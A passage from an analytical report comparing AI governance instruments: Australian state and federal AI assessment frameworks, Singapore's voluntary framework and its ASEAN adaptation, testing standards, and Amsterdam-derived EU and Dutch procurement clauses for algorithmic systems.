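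Western Australia also widened the rules, requiring agencies to assess systems they already use, common commercial tools such as large language models, and software that follows fixed rules. iTnews linked the inclusion of fixed-rule software to Robodebt, a federal scheme that used automated income calculations to demand welfare repayments people often didn't owe. Agencies now submit their assessments to a central office for inclusion in the state's AI register, according to the WA Government.

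The government of the Australian Capital Territory, the small jurisdiction around Canberra, acknowledges in a draft policy of July 2024 that its framework "draws on the National and NSW AI Assurance Frameworks" (ACT Government, 2024). The draft questionnaire, ACT Government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template*, repeats New South Wales's nine examples of exempt products in the same order, from "personal digital assistant" to "digital thermometer". It takes the eight principles from the national framework.

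The draft keeps the four separate officers and the rule that an unanswered question counts as midrange risk, though a footnote in the policy allows small projects to combine roles. It drops the money triggers and sends every project with a medium or high rating to an advisory group. It also adds questions about carbon emissions and the effect on public servants, and requires consultation with staff and unions if the system could displace employees. The group is less independent than the New South Wales reviewers because most of its members are executives from the departments whose projects it considers, although the territory's human rights commission has a seat.

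Both jurisdictions could keep "must" because each was writing rules for its own agencies and was able to set up a reviewing body.

### The federal government's own assessment

The federal government's first policy on AI use, which took effect in September 2024, imposed lighter duties. According to InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*, agencies had 90 days to name accountable officials, who had to report any new high-risk use to the Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees federal digital policy. Agencies also had to publish statements about how they used AI, but they did not have to complete an impact assessment.

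That month the Digital Transformation Agency began testing one, which it called the pilot AI assurance framework. Its *Findings and recommendations* says staff from 21 agencies volunteered. IDM's *Federal AI Assessment Framework Begins Pilot Phase* describes how teams answered basic questions about the project and about alternatives to AI, then went on to a fuller assessment if they found medium or higher risk. More than half of the survey responses rated the process useful, and the same proportion said it had helped them manage risks that their agency's existing processes would have missed, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*. However, participants found it hard to rate the risk. They were also volunteers, so a reluctant agency would probably have been less enthusiastic.

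A technical standard followed in July 2025 to support agencies that deliver services with AI (Pollock, 2026, *NSW govt redesigns AI framework for agencies*). Lucy Poole of the Digital Transformation Agency presented the standard as part of a move from experiments to wide deployment, according to IDM's *Government AI Survey Reveals Adoption Gaps*. She repeated a line from Liming Zhu of Data61 that brakes "help us go faster".

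An updated policy introduced the binding duty on 1 December 2025. Agencies must start assessing new uses of AI within its scope by 15 December 2026, almost five years after New South Wales imposed its requirement. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* gives them until 30 April 2027 to deal with systems they already use. An agency may use its own process instead of the official tool only if that process includes all of the tool's provisions and never produces a lower risk rating.

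One officer must complete each assessment and another must approve it. If every risk is low, the team can finish after four of the twelve sections. For a medium-risk use, the agency "should consider" extra governance. The agency must refer a high-risk use to a designated board or a senior executive. Once it decides to deploy a high-risk use, it must report the use to the Digital Transformation Agency and review it at least once a year. ACS (2025), the professional body for Australia's technology workers, notes that the policy excludes early experiments if they create no privacy or security risks.

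The federal rules have stricter requirements for systems after launch than New South Wales had in 2022, but weaker requirements for independent review beforehand. The required approvers for a high-risk system all work for the agency that wants to use it, whereas New South Wales sent such systems to a committee that included outside experts. Federal agencies keep their registers of AI uses internal, and unlike Canada's departments, they don't have to publish completed assessments under the assessment rules.

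How much New South Wales influenced the federal tool is less clear. The Digital Transformation Agency traces the tool to its own pilot and the national ethics principles, and does not mention the state. The national framework is at most an indirect link. The agency also renamed the "assurance framework" an "impact assessment tool" to describe its purpose better. New South Wales had replaced "assurance" with "assessment" in the title of its framework in 2024.

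### New South Wales rewrites its original

The state's July 2024 revision came a few weeks after the national agreement. The 2022 version already had the A$5 million threshold, and a project went to the committee if it cost more than that *or* had at least midrange residual risk. The government's 2024 announcement instead described projects that cost more than A$5 million *and* were higher risk.

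Taken literally, this wording would have let a cheap but dangerous system avoid the committee, which was probably not the intention. Australian Government Architecture's *NSW artificial intelligence assessment framework*, an entry in a federal catalogue, describes projects going to the committee whenever residual risk "remains high or greater", without mentioning cost. Digital NSW's *What's new in the Digital Assurance Framework and AI Assessment Framework* allowed for central oversight of smaller projects if they were high risk. In all the accounts, midrange risk was no longer enough to require external review, and InnovationAus reported that only systems with high residual risk would need it.

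The revision did add safeguards. Before starting, a team had to answer seven screening questions, such as whether the system influenced decisions with legal effect or was trained on sensitive data. A single yes meant potentially "elevated risk" and extra mitigation, and teams had to answer yes if unsure, according to NSW Government's *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024). The state designated generative AI as higher risk. By December 2024, Digital NSW's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024) also expected agencies to report publicly and regularly on high-risk or customer-facing systems, including any incidents. This went further on publication than the 2022 text, but the guidance doesn't show that agencies produced the reports.

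Before the January 2026 redesign, the assessment could take more than 40 hours and needed a lot of expert help even for trivial uses, Daniel Ward of the state's Office for AI explained in Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*. The new version begins with 16 questions and takes about 15 minutes. A formula turns the answers into a risk level and a list of compulsory follow-up work, such as a privacy impact assessment. Most importantly, the formula rates the system before taking any safeguards into account.

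| Version | Who rates the risk | Which risk counts | When the committee must see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | The project team | Risk left after safeguards | Midrange or higher risk, or cost over A$5 million, or money from the Digital Restart Fund |
| 2024 | The project team, after a screening test | Risk left after safeguards | High risk or above, with conflicting accounts of whether cost also mattered |
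| 2026 | A formula, from the team's answers | Risk before safeguards | High or critical risk |

On the 2022 scale, for example, a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services was midrange. A team that thought its safeguards had reduced the risk to low did not have to send the chatbot to the committee, unless the money triggers applied. Under the 2024 rules, a team did not have to send it even if the risk stayed midrange. *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, from the NSW Government, uses this kind of chatbot as its example of a high-risk system under the 2026 version. High-risk systems need privacy, security and legal reviews and must go to the committee regardless of their safeguards.

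This fixes the worst fault of the original, because a team can no longer avoid review by rating its own precautions highly. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* makes a similar point, that an agency cannot treat its work as done once it finishes the form. But the team still supplies the 16 answers, and a team that describes its chatbot as an internal search tool will get a lower rating.

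The new version also dropped some requirements. Most of the detailed examination is now in a "deep dive" section, which Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024, since updated for the new version) calls "optional but recommended". In 2022 a team whose system acted on live data had to work through all 25 questions and write down its reasons, and other teams could skip only the first six. According to the same page, teams now name a responsible officer, whereas the 2022 form needed four different people. Ward maintains that the new version keeps all the depth of the old one and brings it up when a team needs it. Making the deep dive optional is surely a good trade for low-risk uses, since few people would spend 40 hours honestly assessing a meeting-room booking tool, but it is harder to see why it is optional for a critical system.

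CSIRO reports that the tool consistently identified high-risk cases in testing, but gives no error rates. Its Data61 researchers, who refined the state's scoring model, tested the tool's logic on more than 2,400 uses of AI, according to CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI*. Only 20 of these were reference cases with a known correct rating. Some of the 20 came from examples in the EU AI Act, which was also a source for the tool's risk categories, so some agreement between the tool's ratings and the known ratings was built in.

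The state describes the redesign as aligned with the national framework and the EU AI Act. The national framework has no risk categories, scores or triggers to copy, so it can only have influenced the redesign's principles and general approach. But the Act lists specific high-risk uses, which a formula can check against. The clearest national influence on the state came in August 2026, when a new operational policy replaced the state's AI ethics policy with Australia's AI Ethics Principles, as Gliddon (2026) reported in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*.

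That policy also requires agencies to register every use of AI on a state platform, which should finally give officials a total to compare with the number of reviews. The policy exempts automation that follows predefined rules, unless it generates predictions or recommendations used in decisions. Western Australia included rule-following software because of Robodebt, and New South Wales had a similar case in the Revenue NSW debts. The exemption could cover a system like the Revenue NSW one, depending on how an agency interprets the condition about predictions and recommendations.

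The committee is still advisory. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* lists independent experts and public servants as members and leaves agencies with "full decision-making authority", so departments can still ignore the committee's advice, as they could in 2022.

### The link to the ISO/IEC standards

New South Wales might also have influenced the international standards on AI. ISO had already based its general risk-management standard on an Australian and New Zealand one. Aurelie Jacquet, who chaired Australia's standards committee on AI, was also one of the eleven founding members of the state's AI advisory committee, as Brookes reported in *Ian Oppermann on govt AI assurance frameworks*. That advisory committee's first job was to develop the assurance framework.

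Jacquet could have carried ideas in either direction, but no acknowledgement, official statement or matching passage has come to light. The written evidence suggests that ideas moved from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, to New South Wales. The state's 2022 framework has several pages about the committee's work and says the committee was already developing a certifiable management system for AI. That project became ISO/IEC 42001, so the state's questionnaire cannot have been its origin, although it could have influenced comments on later drafts.

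Later Australian documents also draw on the standards. Western Australia took its definition of AI from ISO/IEC 22989, and the national framework advises governments to align with ISO/IEC 42001 and two other standards "where practical". New South Wales no longer lists Jacquet as a committee member.

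## Singapore's voluntary framework, the ASEAN guide and proposals for testing standards

Singapore's government wrote its AI guidance with foreign readers in mind. When it released the second edition of its Model AI Governance Framework at Davos in January 2020, it believed the country's approach could "serve as a common global reference point", according to CUJO AI's *Singapore and World Economic Forum Driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), a software company's copy of the press release. The framework is voluntary guidance for companies. Four years later, its four headings and some of its sentences reappeared in the guide that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN, 2024) published for its ten member states at the time.

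### What the framework asks of companies

Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), published the first edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) to turn existing ethical principles into "pragmatic measures that businesses can adopt". In the second edition, *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the regulator settled on two principles: decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should put human interests first.

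The practical advice covers four areas. Under internal governance, companies should make particular staff responsible for each AI system and make sure managers hear about problems. Under human involvement, they should decide how much control people keep over the system's decisions. Operations management covers the data and the model, including where the data came from and whether the model handles faulty input. Stakeholder communication includes telling customers that a product uses AI, explaining decisions and giving people a way to ask for a review.

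The advice on human involvement has the clearest method. A company places its system on a grid by the severity and probability of possible harm, then picks one of three arrangements. With a "human in the loop", nothing happens until a person approves it. With a "human over the loop", a person supervises and can take over. With a "human out of the loop", the system acts alone. Grab, a ride-hailing company, makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. It reasoned that nobody could review them in time and that a poor match rarely hurts anyone, so it left people out of the loop. Suade Labs, whose software helps banks comply with regulations, kept an expert in the loop because a wrong suggestion could be expensive. The grid's axes have no numbers and each company defines "harm" for itself, so two lenders with the same software could reasonably choose different arrangements.

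Much of the rest consists of steps that companies "can consider". The framework isn't aimed at companies that only use off-the-shelf software with AI features. PDPC treats explainability, robustness and regular tuning as fairly essential, but regards traceability and auditability as expensive extras for selected features. An annex reserves algorithm audits for cases where a regulator requests one.

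According to the press release, fifteen global companies had adopted the framework. The second edition uses the practices of eight companies as examples, and its acknowledgements list all eight among those that gave feedback on it. These examples are good evidence that the advice is workable, but they can't show what a less interested company would do.

### Fairness, from principle to test result

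Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which also acts as the privacy regulator, launched the software toolkit AI Verify in 2022. The toolkit combines process checks, in which a company shows that it has followed a procedure, with technical tests, which run the model and measure what it does. According to ASEAN, it uses both for explainability, fairness and robustness, but only process checks for transparency, security, accountability, data governance and human-centricity.

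Suppose a bank wants to check a model that approves loans. The principle is only that decisions should be fair, and PDPC concedes that perfect fairness is impossible. Under the framework's more specific section on operations, the bank should ask whether its training data leave out some of the people who will apply, and it could test the model on different demographic groups to see whether any does systematically better or worse. A process check would involve looking for records of this work, such as who chose the groups and why.

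The technical test compares outcomes between groups. The framework contains one worked fairness threshold, from pymetrics, a company that sells hiring assessments. It follows a rule of thumb from US employment law, under which the selection rate for a protected group must be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. If a model selects 50 of 100 men, it must select at least 40 of 100 women. Here is an invented result for the bank, based on old applications where it knows who could repay:

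| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 50 | 40 |
| Able to repay | 60 | 60 |
| Able to repay, but refused | 12 | 24 |

The model approves women at exactly 80% of the rate for men, so it passes. But it refuses 40% of the women who could repay and only 20% of the men who could, so a test that compared wrongful refusals on the same data would show women faring twice as badly.

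PDPC also suggests counterfactual fairness testing, which checks whether a decision would stay the same if a sensitive attribute were different. In the simplest version, the bank changes the recorded gender on each application, reruns the model and counts the decisions that change. A count of zero is some evidence of fairness, but the model could still be biased because a job title or a gap in employment can stand in for gender. ASEAN lists this problem as "proxy bias".

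AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark. The bank chooses the fairness measure and how large a gap to tolerate, so the test is only as strict as those choices. The report is still better than a written assurance that the bank takes fairness seriously, because someone else with the same model and data can rerun the test and dispute the results.

### What ASEAN copied and what it changed

Digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN guide in Singapore on 2 February 2024, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. ASEAN describes its risk assessment template as "adapted from" the self-assessment guide that accompanies Singapore's framework. The ASEAN guide and Singapore's framework define the same four areas in almost the same words, and they use the same grid and the same three arrangements for human control. The drafters also consulted UNESCO's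 recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's ethics guidelines.

| Part | Singapore, 2020 | ASEAN, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Two | Seven, including security, privacy and accountability |
| Internal governance | Clear roles, and a coordinating body if necessary | Much the same, with more on ethics boards and on referring risky cases upwards |
| Human involvement | Grid and three arrangements | The same, plus three risk tiers |
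| Operations | Models "could also be checked" for bias across groups | Deployers "should conduct regular testing" for bias and correct it |
| Communication | If customers can't opt out, consider a way for them to have decisions reviewed | If users can't opt out, collect their feedback |
| Algorithm audits | An annex on when to hold one | No equivalent annex |
| Advice to governments | None | Skills, investment, research, public awareness and a regional working group |

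The ASEAN guide has firmer wording on bias testing than Singapore's framework, and it adds a warning about people who approve whatever the system recommends out of habit. For people who can't opt out, however, Singapore's framework recommends a way to have their case reconsidered, while the ASEAN guide recommends collecting their feedback, which is a much weaker remedy. The guide does recommend review channels elsewhere, in nearly the same words as Singapore's framework.

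The ASEAN guide's new risk tiers are unclear about harm that is frequent but trivial. The guide puts a system in the high-risk tier, under close human control, if it has high severity "and/or" high probability of harm. Singapore's framework gives the example of an online shop that recommends food. The shop may often recommend something a customer doesn't want, but the harm is trivial, so the framework lets the system run without human involvement. Read literally, the ASEAN tiers would make the same system high risk, although the guide itself uses product recommendations to illustrate systems that need no human intervention.

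Other changes reflect the differences between the ten states. The guide asks companies to consider local norms and uneven levels of digital development, and it points to separate data-protection laws in six countries. The US-ASEAN Business Council attributes the light-touch approach partly to members' differing digital readiness and institutional capacity. But three of the six organisations used as examples in the guide are Singaporean: a health technology company, the education ministry and the government's digital group.

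The answers to the five questions are the same for both documents. Compliance is voluntary, and the advice applies only if a company decides to use it. The company checks itself or can hire an auditor. Both documents encourage it to tell customers that it uses AI, but neither requires it to publish an assessment. Ignoring the advice has no consequence, although data-protection laws and rules for particular industries still apply.

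ASEAN members have since taken different approaches. Malaysia published its own voluntary guidelines in September 2024. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk and places binding duties on the companies behind them. The ASEAN guide may have helped officials in either country frame the subject, but it contains no binding duties, so Vietnam's must have come from elsewhere.

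### Generative AI and agents

In May 2024 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a body it had set up to develop the toolkit with industry, published a separate framework for generative AI. It has nine headings: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research, and AI for public good. In January 2025 ASEAN (2025) published a generative AI supplement to its guide with the same nine headings in the same order. ASEAN is very unlikely to have arrived at that list independently.

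The ASEAN supplement gives weaker advice than Singapore's framework, which discusses what developers, companies and governments should do. The supplement addresses its recommendations to regional policymakers, leaves out recommendations to national ones, and calls its proposals "areas for ASEAN to explore". Singapore's section on accountability discusses indemnities and no-fault insurance as a safety net for people harmed by AI. The regional version keeps the comparison with cloud computing, where provider and customer share responsibility, and proposes forums that might produce a voluntary framework. On incident reporting, it suggests agreeing on what an incident is and how to track one. This is a sensible first step, but it doesn't tell a company whom to notify or when.

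The supplement is more concrete about testing. It proposes regional benchmarks that reflect Southeast Asian languages and cultures, along with an agreed list of preferred testing tools. Singapore would already have a candidate for that list in Project Moonshot, the supplement's featured example. IMDA and its partners built this open-source toolkit for large language models in June 2024. Moonshot scores a model's answers to a set of questions and generates hostile prompts to see whether the model produces harmful content. It reports the results in a form that managers without technical training can read.

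The supplement leaves the most serious risks, which are help with biological weapons, loss of human control and autonomous systems that pursue harmful goals, for "future consideration". Singapore's IMDA addressed some of these a year later, in a January 2026 framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. The framework, which is voluntary like its predecessors, advises companies to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, to set points at which a person must approve its actions, to test and monitor it, and to tell users what they remain responsible for. An outsider could check such controls fairly easily, because an agent either has access to a payment system, for example, or doesn't.

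### From the toolkit to international standards

Singapore has also published crosswalks between AI Verify and other documents. A crosswalk is a table that pairs each item in one text with the nearest item in another. IMDA and NIST, the US standards agency, completed one between AI Verify and the NIST framework in October 2023. A crosswalk with ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, followed in May 2024. The *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, lists the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk among the committee's press coverage.

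A crosswalk saves work, because a company that has already collected evidence for AI Verify can see which parts of the other document it helps with. It reveals little about whether one document influenced the other. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 five months before the crosswalk came out, so the crosswalk can't have shaped the standard. A match may also be loose. AI Verify can measure the gap between two groups of loan applicants, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers the bank's processes.

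The standards that could affect testing directly are in the ISO/IEC 42119 series. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 develops them in a group it shares with the software engineering committee, and both of the group's convenors come from the British standards body. None of the convenors listed in the plan represents Singapore, but a convenor only chairs a working group. Any national member can propose a standard, and separate editors manage the drafting, so Singapore could have had a larger part in a particular standard than the list suggests.

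Part 8 is closest to Singapore's work on generative AI. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, says part 8 covers how to build a good benchmark and how to assess generative systems that respond to prompts, including by red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. But in its 2025 plan, the committee described part 8 as a specification for testing systems that keep learning after launch, and put it at least five years away. The numbering was probably provisional, and the committee seems to have given the number to a more urgent project.

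MLCommons also connects the two efforts. It is helping to draft part 8. Parts 2 and 3, which the committee has approved for publication, cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. ASEAN names it as a partner that supplied Project Moonshot with benchmarks that aren't publicly available. The same people could therefore carry methods between Singapore's toolkit and the international standards. This is weak evidence of influence, since MLCommons, an American-led consortium, could have brought the same ideas to both without Singapore's help.

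A testing standard would matter more than another set of principles. If part 8 specifies how to run a benchmark and report the results, a government buying a chatbot could write the standard into its contract, and a supplier that skipped the test would lose the sale.

### Does it matter that nothing binding travels?

Supporters see the voluntary approach as an advantage. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs argues in the National Law Review that guidance in place of regulation "strikes a healthy balance" in a diverse region where many markets are at an early stage. The argument has some merit, since ten governments with very different laws and budgets agreed on a common text without first having to create a regulator. Unlike the New South Wales questionnaire, Singapore's framework imposed no duties that could be lost as it spread. A bank in Manila and a software vendor in Jakarta can now mean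 the same thing by "human in the loop", which makes contracts and later laws easier to write.

One objection to Singapore's voluntary framework is that companies can adopt its vocabulary and leave out the expensive parts. Two of the most specific practices it describes support this objection, because in both cases an outside authority had given the company a reason to produce evidence. pymetrics took its 80% threshold from American employment rules. Symphony AyasdiAI, which builds models for banks, documents each step partly because its clients have to explain their models to the US Federal Reserve. The framework describes these practices but has no such authority behind it.

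The objection is more convincing for duties than for tests, because a fairness test works the same way on any computer. But neither document requires the company most likely to fail the test to run it.

The ASEAN guide describes mandatory rules that Singapore's government set for its own teams building products with large language models. A team can experiment internally without permission, but it needs approval from a central AI group before it tries the product on anyone outside the team, and again before full release. For public-facing products, the national AI office also calls for measures against hostile prompts. The guide presents these rules in boxes as an example, and companies and other governments don't have to follow them.

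## Buying rules: Amsterdam's contract clauses and San José's vendor documents

A government without a law on AI can still bind the companies that sell to it by writing requirements into the purchase contract. If a supplier breaks one, the government can insist on a repair, claim damages or end the contract. A city buying software can therefore make the vendor run a fairness test, which Singapore's framework cannot do. Amsterdam wrote standard terms of this kind for algorithms, and a Dutch lawyer later turned them into model clauses for the European Union. San José, in California, shared its vendor documents with hundreds of other public agencies.

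Contracts have limits that laws don't. They apply only to companies that want the sale, and they don't cover software that a government writes itself. Normally only the buyer can enforce them, so a resident harmed by the software depends on the city to act. A small town that buys a few licences from a very large vendor has little bargaining power.

### What Amsterdam asks of a supplier

Amsterdam had a legal reason to want such terms. The highest Dutch administrative court had ruled that public bodies must be able to explain how their algorithmic systems reach a particular result. Jeroen Naves, a lawyer at Pels Rijcken, described the ruling at the European Commission's webinar *Public procurement of AI* (2021). The ruling bound the city but not its suppliers. If a resident appealed against a decision that rested on bought software, officials might have to explain a calculation that only the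 vendor understood.

Sources disagree about when the city wrote its clauses. The EU text gives 2018. An account of the project, NGI's *Public procurement conditions for trustworthy AI and algorithmic systems*, says that work began in late 2019 with lawyers, procurement experts, suppliers and developers. A draft in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de AI* mentions purchasing terms that the city registered in May 2020, so the later date is probably right. (The "AI" in that title is the Dutch abbreviation for the city's general purchasing terms.)

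The clauses cover "software that automatically makes predictions, makes decisions and/or gives advice", in the webinar's translation, if it uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning logic, so even a simple scoring formula counts. A smart-city report from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, explains that this matters because governments often use software that doesn't learn but can still seriously affect residents. The clauses apply when the city uses a system for decisions with a significant effect on residents, visitors or local businesses, for enforcement or fraud investigations, or for decisions about its own staff.

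Suppliers worry about trade secrets, and Amsterdam's answer was to split transparency into three kinds with different rules.

| | What the supplier provides | When | What the city may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural transparency | The system's purpose, the choices and assumptions behind it, the categories of data, the human involvement, the risks and the measures against them | Whenever the city asks | Share and publish it |
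| Technical transparency | Source code, specifications, development data, reasons for choosing the model, performance | For an audit | Keep confidential parts secret and normally destroy them afterwards |
| Explainability | The main factors behind one result, and the changes in input that would have altered it | Whenever the city has to explain a result | Share and publish it |

Suppose software bought by the city flags a café owner's permit application for a fraud check. The explanation might be that the address on the form didn't match the one in the business register, and that a matching address would have avoided the flag. The owner can then correct the address or dispute the record. If the case goes to court, the supplier must also provide any technical information the owner needs to test the decision.

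A supplier can avoid giving the city its source code if it gives the code to an independent auditor appointed by the city and pays any extra cost. But its secrets are less safe than they appear in the table, because where two kinds of transparency cover the same information, the city may choose which rule applies, and the rule on explanations allows publication.

The supplier's duty on data quality depends on where the data came from. The supplier must take reasonable measures against errors and bias in data the city provided, while for other data it must ensure that somebody followed a reasoned approach to preventing them. For software that existed before the contract, the supplier vouches that this was done, so a vendor cannot excuse an old product because it predates the deal. The supplier also declares that the system works accurately and correctly, but the clauses give no figure for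 accuracy. Naves told the webinar that standards were still under development, so the drafters concentrated on the process for managing risk.

The audit clause is the strongest. The city may inspect the supplier once a year, and the supplier must open its premises, make staff available for interviews and hand over the technical information. The city then writes a report and sets a reasonable deadline for fixing any problems. A supplier that misses the deadline is automatically in default. The city may publish the audit's conclusions despite the promise of confidentiality. The city pays the auditor and some of the supplier's costs, but it owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a substantial breach.

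Other clauses cover the end of the contract. The city owns the data it supplied and the data the work generated, and it can demand them in a common file format or have the supplier destroy them and prove it. Without these rights, a city could lose years of records when it changed vendors. The supplier's duty to explain continues after the contract, but it then only has to make an effort, for a reasonable fee, and no longer has to guarantee the result.

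### Two descendants

Amsterdam wanted others to copy its contract clauses. In 2020, according to NGI, the city joined Helsinki, the innovation charity Nesta, the Mozilla Foundation and the AI Now Institute in asking the European Commission to support common requirements for buying algorithmic systems. Prinsen and Naves (2023) explained in *Instruments for trustworthy Algorithmic Systems* that Amsterdam's text suited Dutch law and needed rewriting for other countries. They kept its terms on data ownership, audits and transparency, and added requirements for high-risk systems from the draft EU AI Act, such as record-keeping and human oversight.

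*Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Naves, 2023) states that the clauses "are based on" Amsterdam's, and the Dutch text of the lighter version, the Public Buyers Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023), has the same acknowledgement. Several city networks also took part in the work, according to CIDOB's *AI Contract clauses for the Procurement of European Public Authorities*. The resulting clauses have no terms on payment, liability or delivery, so a buyer attaches them as a schedule to an ordinary contract.

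The clauses come in two versions, one for high-risk systems and a light one for everything else. Both came out in September 2023, and updated texts followed in March 2025 with a commentary, after the EU had adopted the AI Act. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is a work in progress, not an official position. Buyers use the clauses voluntarily.

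Amsterdam's wording also reached the terms Dutch municipalities use to buy information technology. VNG Realisatie, the executive arm of the association of Dutch municipalities, publishes these terms, and *GIBIT 2025* (2026) is the latest edition. *GIBIT 2025* has a definition of an algorithmic system that closely follows the city's. It also lists the same data faults for suppliers to prevent ("socially constructed distortion, inaccuracies, errors, mistakes" and bias), in the same order and with the same Dutch gloss on the English word "bias". The articles on algorithms don't mention Amsterdam, but wording this close counts as documented borrowing.

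These national terms bind municipalities much more strongly than the EU clauses do. Municipalities had to use the 2023 edition unless they could explain why not, according to *GIBIT 2023 inkoopvoorwaarden voor ICT diensten- en producten* (2024), the city of Zwolle's proposal to adopt the terms.

### Audit, explanation and data

| | Amsterdam | EU high-risk clauses, September 2023 | GIBIT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
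| Explanation of a decision | Main factors, and what would have changed the result | The same | Enough detail for a court to test the decision |
| Source code | Available for audits | Named only in an optional clause | Not named in the article on algorithms |
| Audit | Once a year, with a right to publish the conclusions | The same, plus an audit after any substantial change | The general right to inspect also covers the model and its data |
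| Use of the buyer's data | Only to perform the contract | The same, unless an annex allows more | Allowed for improving the product, if nobody can trace it to the buyer |

In the April 2023 draft of the EU version, Naves marked the entire article on explaining individual decisions as optional. By September, only the paragraph about source code, data sets and similar material was optional. The September text still omits the duty to help after the contract ends, requiring the supplier to assist only "during the term of the Agreement". Appeals can take years, so a city that has changed vendors may have to defend an old decision with whatever documents it kept.

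The Dutch national terms drop the part about what would have changed the result. The café owner would learn why the software flagged the application, in enough detail to argue about it in court, but wouldn't necessarily learn that correcting the address would have solved the problem. Knowing about the address would be more useful to someone who doesn't want to go to court.

The EU high-risk clauses are slightly stronger on audits than Amsterdam's. They allow another inspection whenever the supplier substantially changes the system, and they deny the supplier reimbursement of its expenses if it has failed in any of its obligations, whereas Amsterdam required a failure on substantial points. But the 2023 light version of the EU clauses contains no audit clause by default. Amsterdam's clauses applied to systems that significantly affected people, while the choice between the EU versions depends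 on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so a system could significantly affect residents and still get the light contract. The buyer would then have to know that an audit clause exists and add it.

The 2023 edition of the Dutch national terms also made inspections harder. According to Zwolle's notes, a municipality must give its reason for an inspection and must first ask for the supplier's existing third-party assurance report. It is fair to spare vendors dozens of near-identical audits, but a general report may not cover the specific model the municipality is worried about.

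The rules on data changed most. The EU clauses keep Amsterdam's ban on other uses and also let the buyer use the supplier's own data sets and ask for copies, unless the annex says otherwise. The Dutch national terms reverse the default by letting a supplier use a municipality's data to improve its product, as long as the improvement cannot be traced to that municipality. The supplier's handling of personal data follows the data-processing agreement. Zwolle's notes explain that an algorithm needs input to improve. That is true, but a vendor with many municipal customers can then use all their data to build a product that no newcomer can match. This could create the dependence on a single vendor that Amsterdam wanted to avoid.

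Before 2023, the national terms capped a supplier's liability for most financial damage at ten times the annual fee per incident. The 2023 edition also cut this cap to twice the annual fee, and the 2025 edition keeps that limit, with exceptions such as intent and gross negligence.

The national terms are firmer than Amsterdam's in one respect. The supplier guarantees that the system is accurate, whereas Amsterdam's supplier only declares it, and a guarantee puts the burden of proof on the supplier if something goes wrong. A municipality can also add stricter clauses, because the specific contract takes precedence over the general terms. Zwolle's notes call the demands on algorithms minimal and say that it may be desirable to expand them in the contract.

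### Who fills in the blanks

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of procurement law, has repeatedly criticized the EU clauses. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, he argues that clauses which pass the EU AI Act's duties down to suppliers also pass down its faults. If the Act's definition of high risk is too narrow or too easy to game, buyers will choose the light contract for systems that need the demanding one. He wrote this during negotiations on the Act, but the concern still applies, because the final text allows a provider to conclude that its system isn't high-risk even though it falls within a listed use.

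He also objects that the clauses contain hardly any requirements, and calls them "an empty regulatory shell". The article on accuracy, for example, refers the reader to an annex that consists of one instruction: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." The annexes on transparency and human oversight contain just as little. The 2025 update left the accuracy annex blank, and Sanchez-Graells found that the new commentary gave little help.

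When a town buys software to spot errors in benefit payments, somebody has to decide whether "accuracy" means catching most of the errors or wrongly accusing few people, what figure is acceptable, and whether the figure must hold for each group of claimants. Unlike the vendor, the town probably doesn't know which figures the product can reach, so it will either cite a technical standard that others wrote or accept the vendor's proposal. Sanchez-Graells calls this technique regulation by contract. He concludes that it gives a regulator's work to buyers who lack a regulator's expertise and makes them "rule-takers". A few highly skilled buyers could fill in the annexes well, but he thinks they would have written similar terms anyway. He wants an independent authority to approve purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them.

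Prinsen and Naves made a more modest case than the one he attacks, arguing that suppliers could accept the Act's best ideas by contract years before the law required it, which would reduce risks in the meantime. They also warned that each buyer must judge whether the clauses are sufficient and proportionate for its system. NGI adds that contracts force people to define vague words like "transparency", and that suppliers want governments to tell them clearly what to expect.

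Sanchez-Graells is right about accuracy, and Amsterdam's original was no better on that point. His objection is weaker against the clauses that came from Amsterdam, because the blank annexes mostly belong to the duties that came from the Act. "Assist the buyer in explaining this decision" and "remedy the defects by the date in the report" work without an annex, and a town with one lawyer and no data scientists could enforce them. He also criticises the article on explanations because it concentrates on technical explanations and may not help an ordinary person understand a result.

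A less visible weakness is that the September 2023 article on risk management lets the supplier judge whether the risk remaining after its precautions is acceptable. The April draft did not include this wording. Until New South Wales redesigned its process in 2026, project teams there could similarly set their own risk ratings and so avoid outside review. An EU buyer that chose the high-risk version can at least send in an auditor.

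### Signs of use

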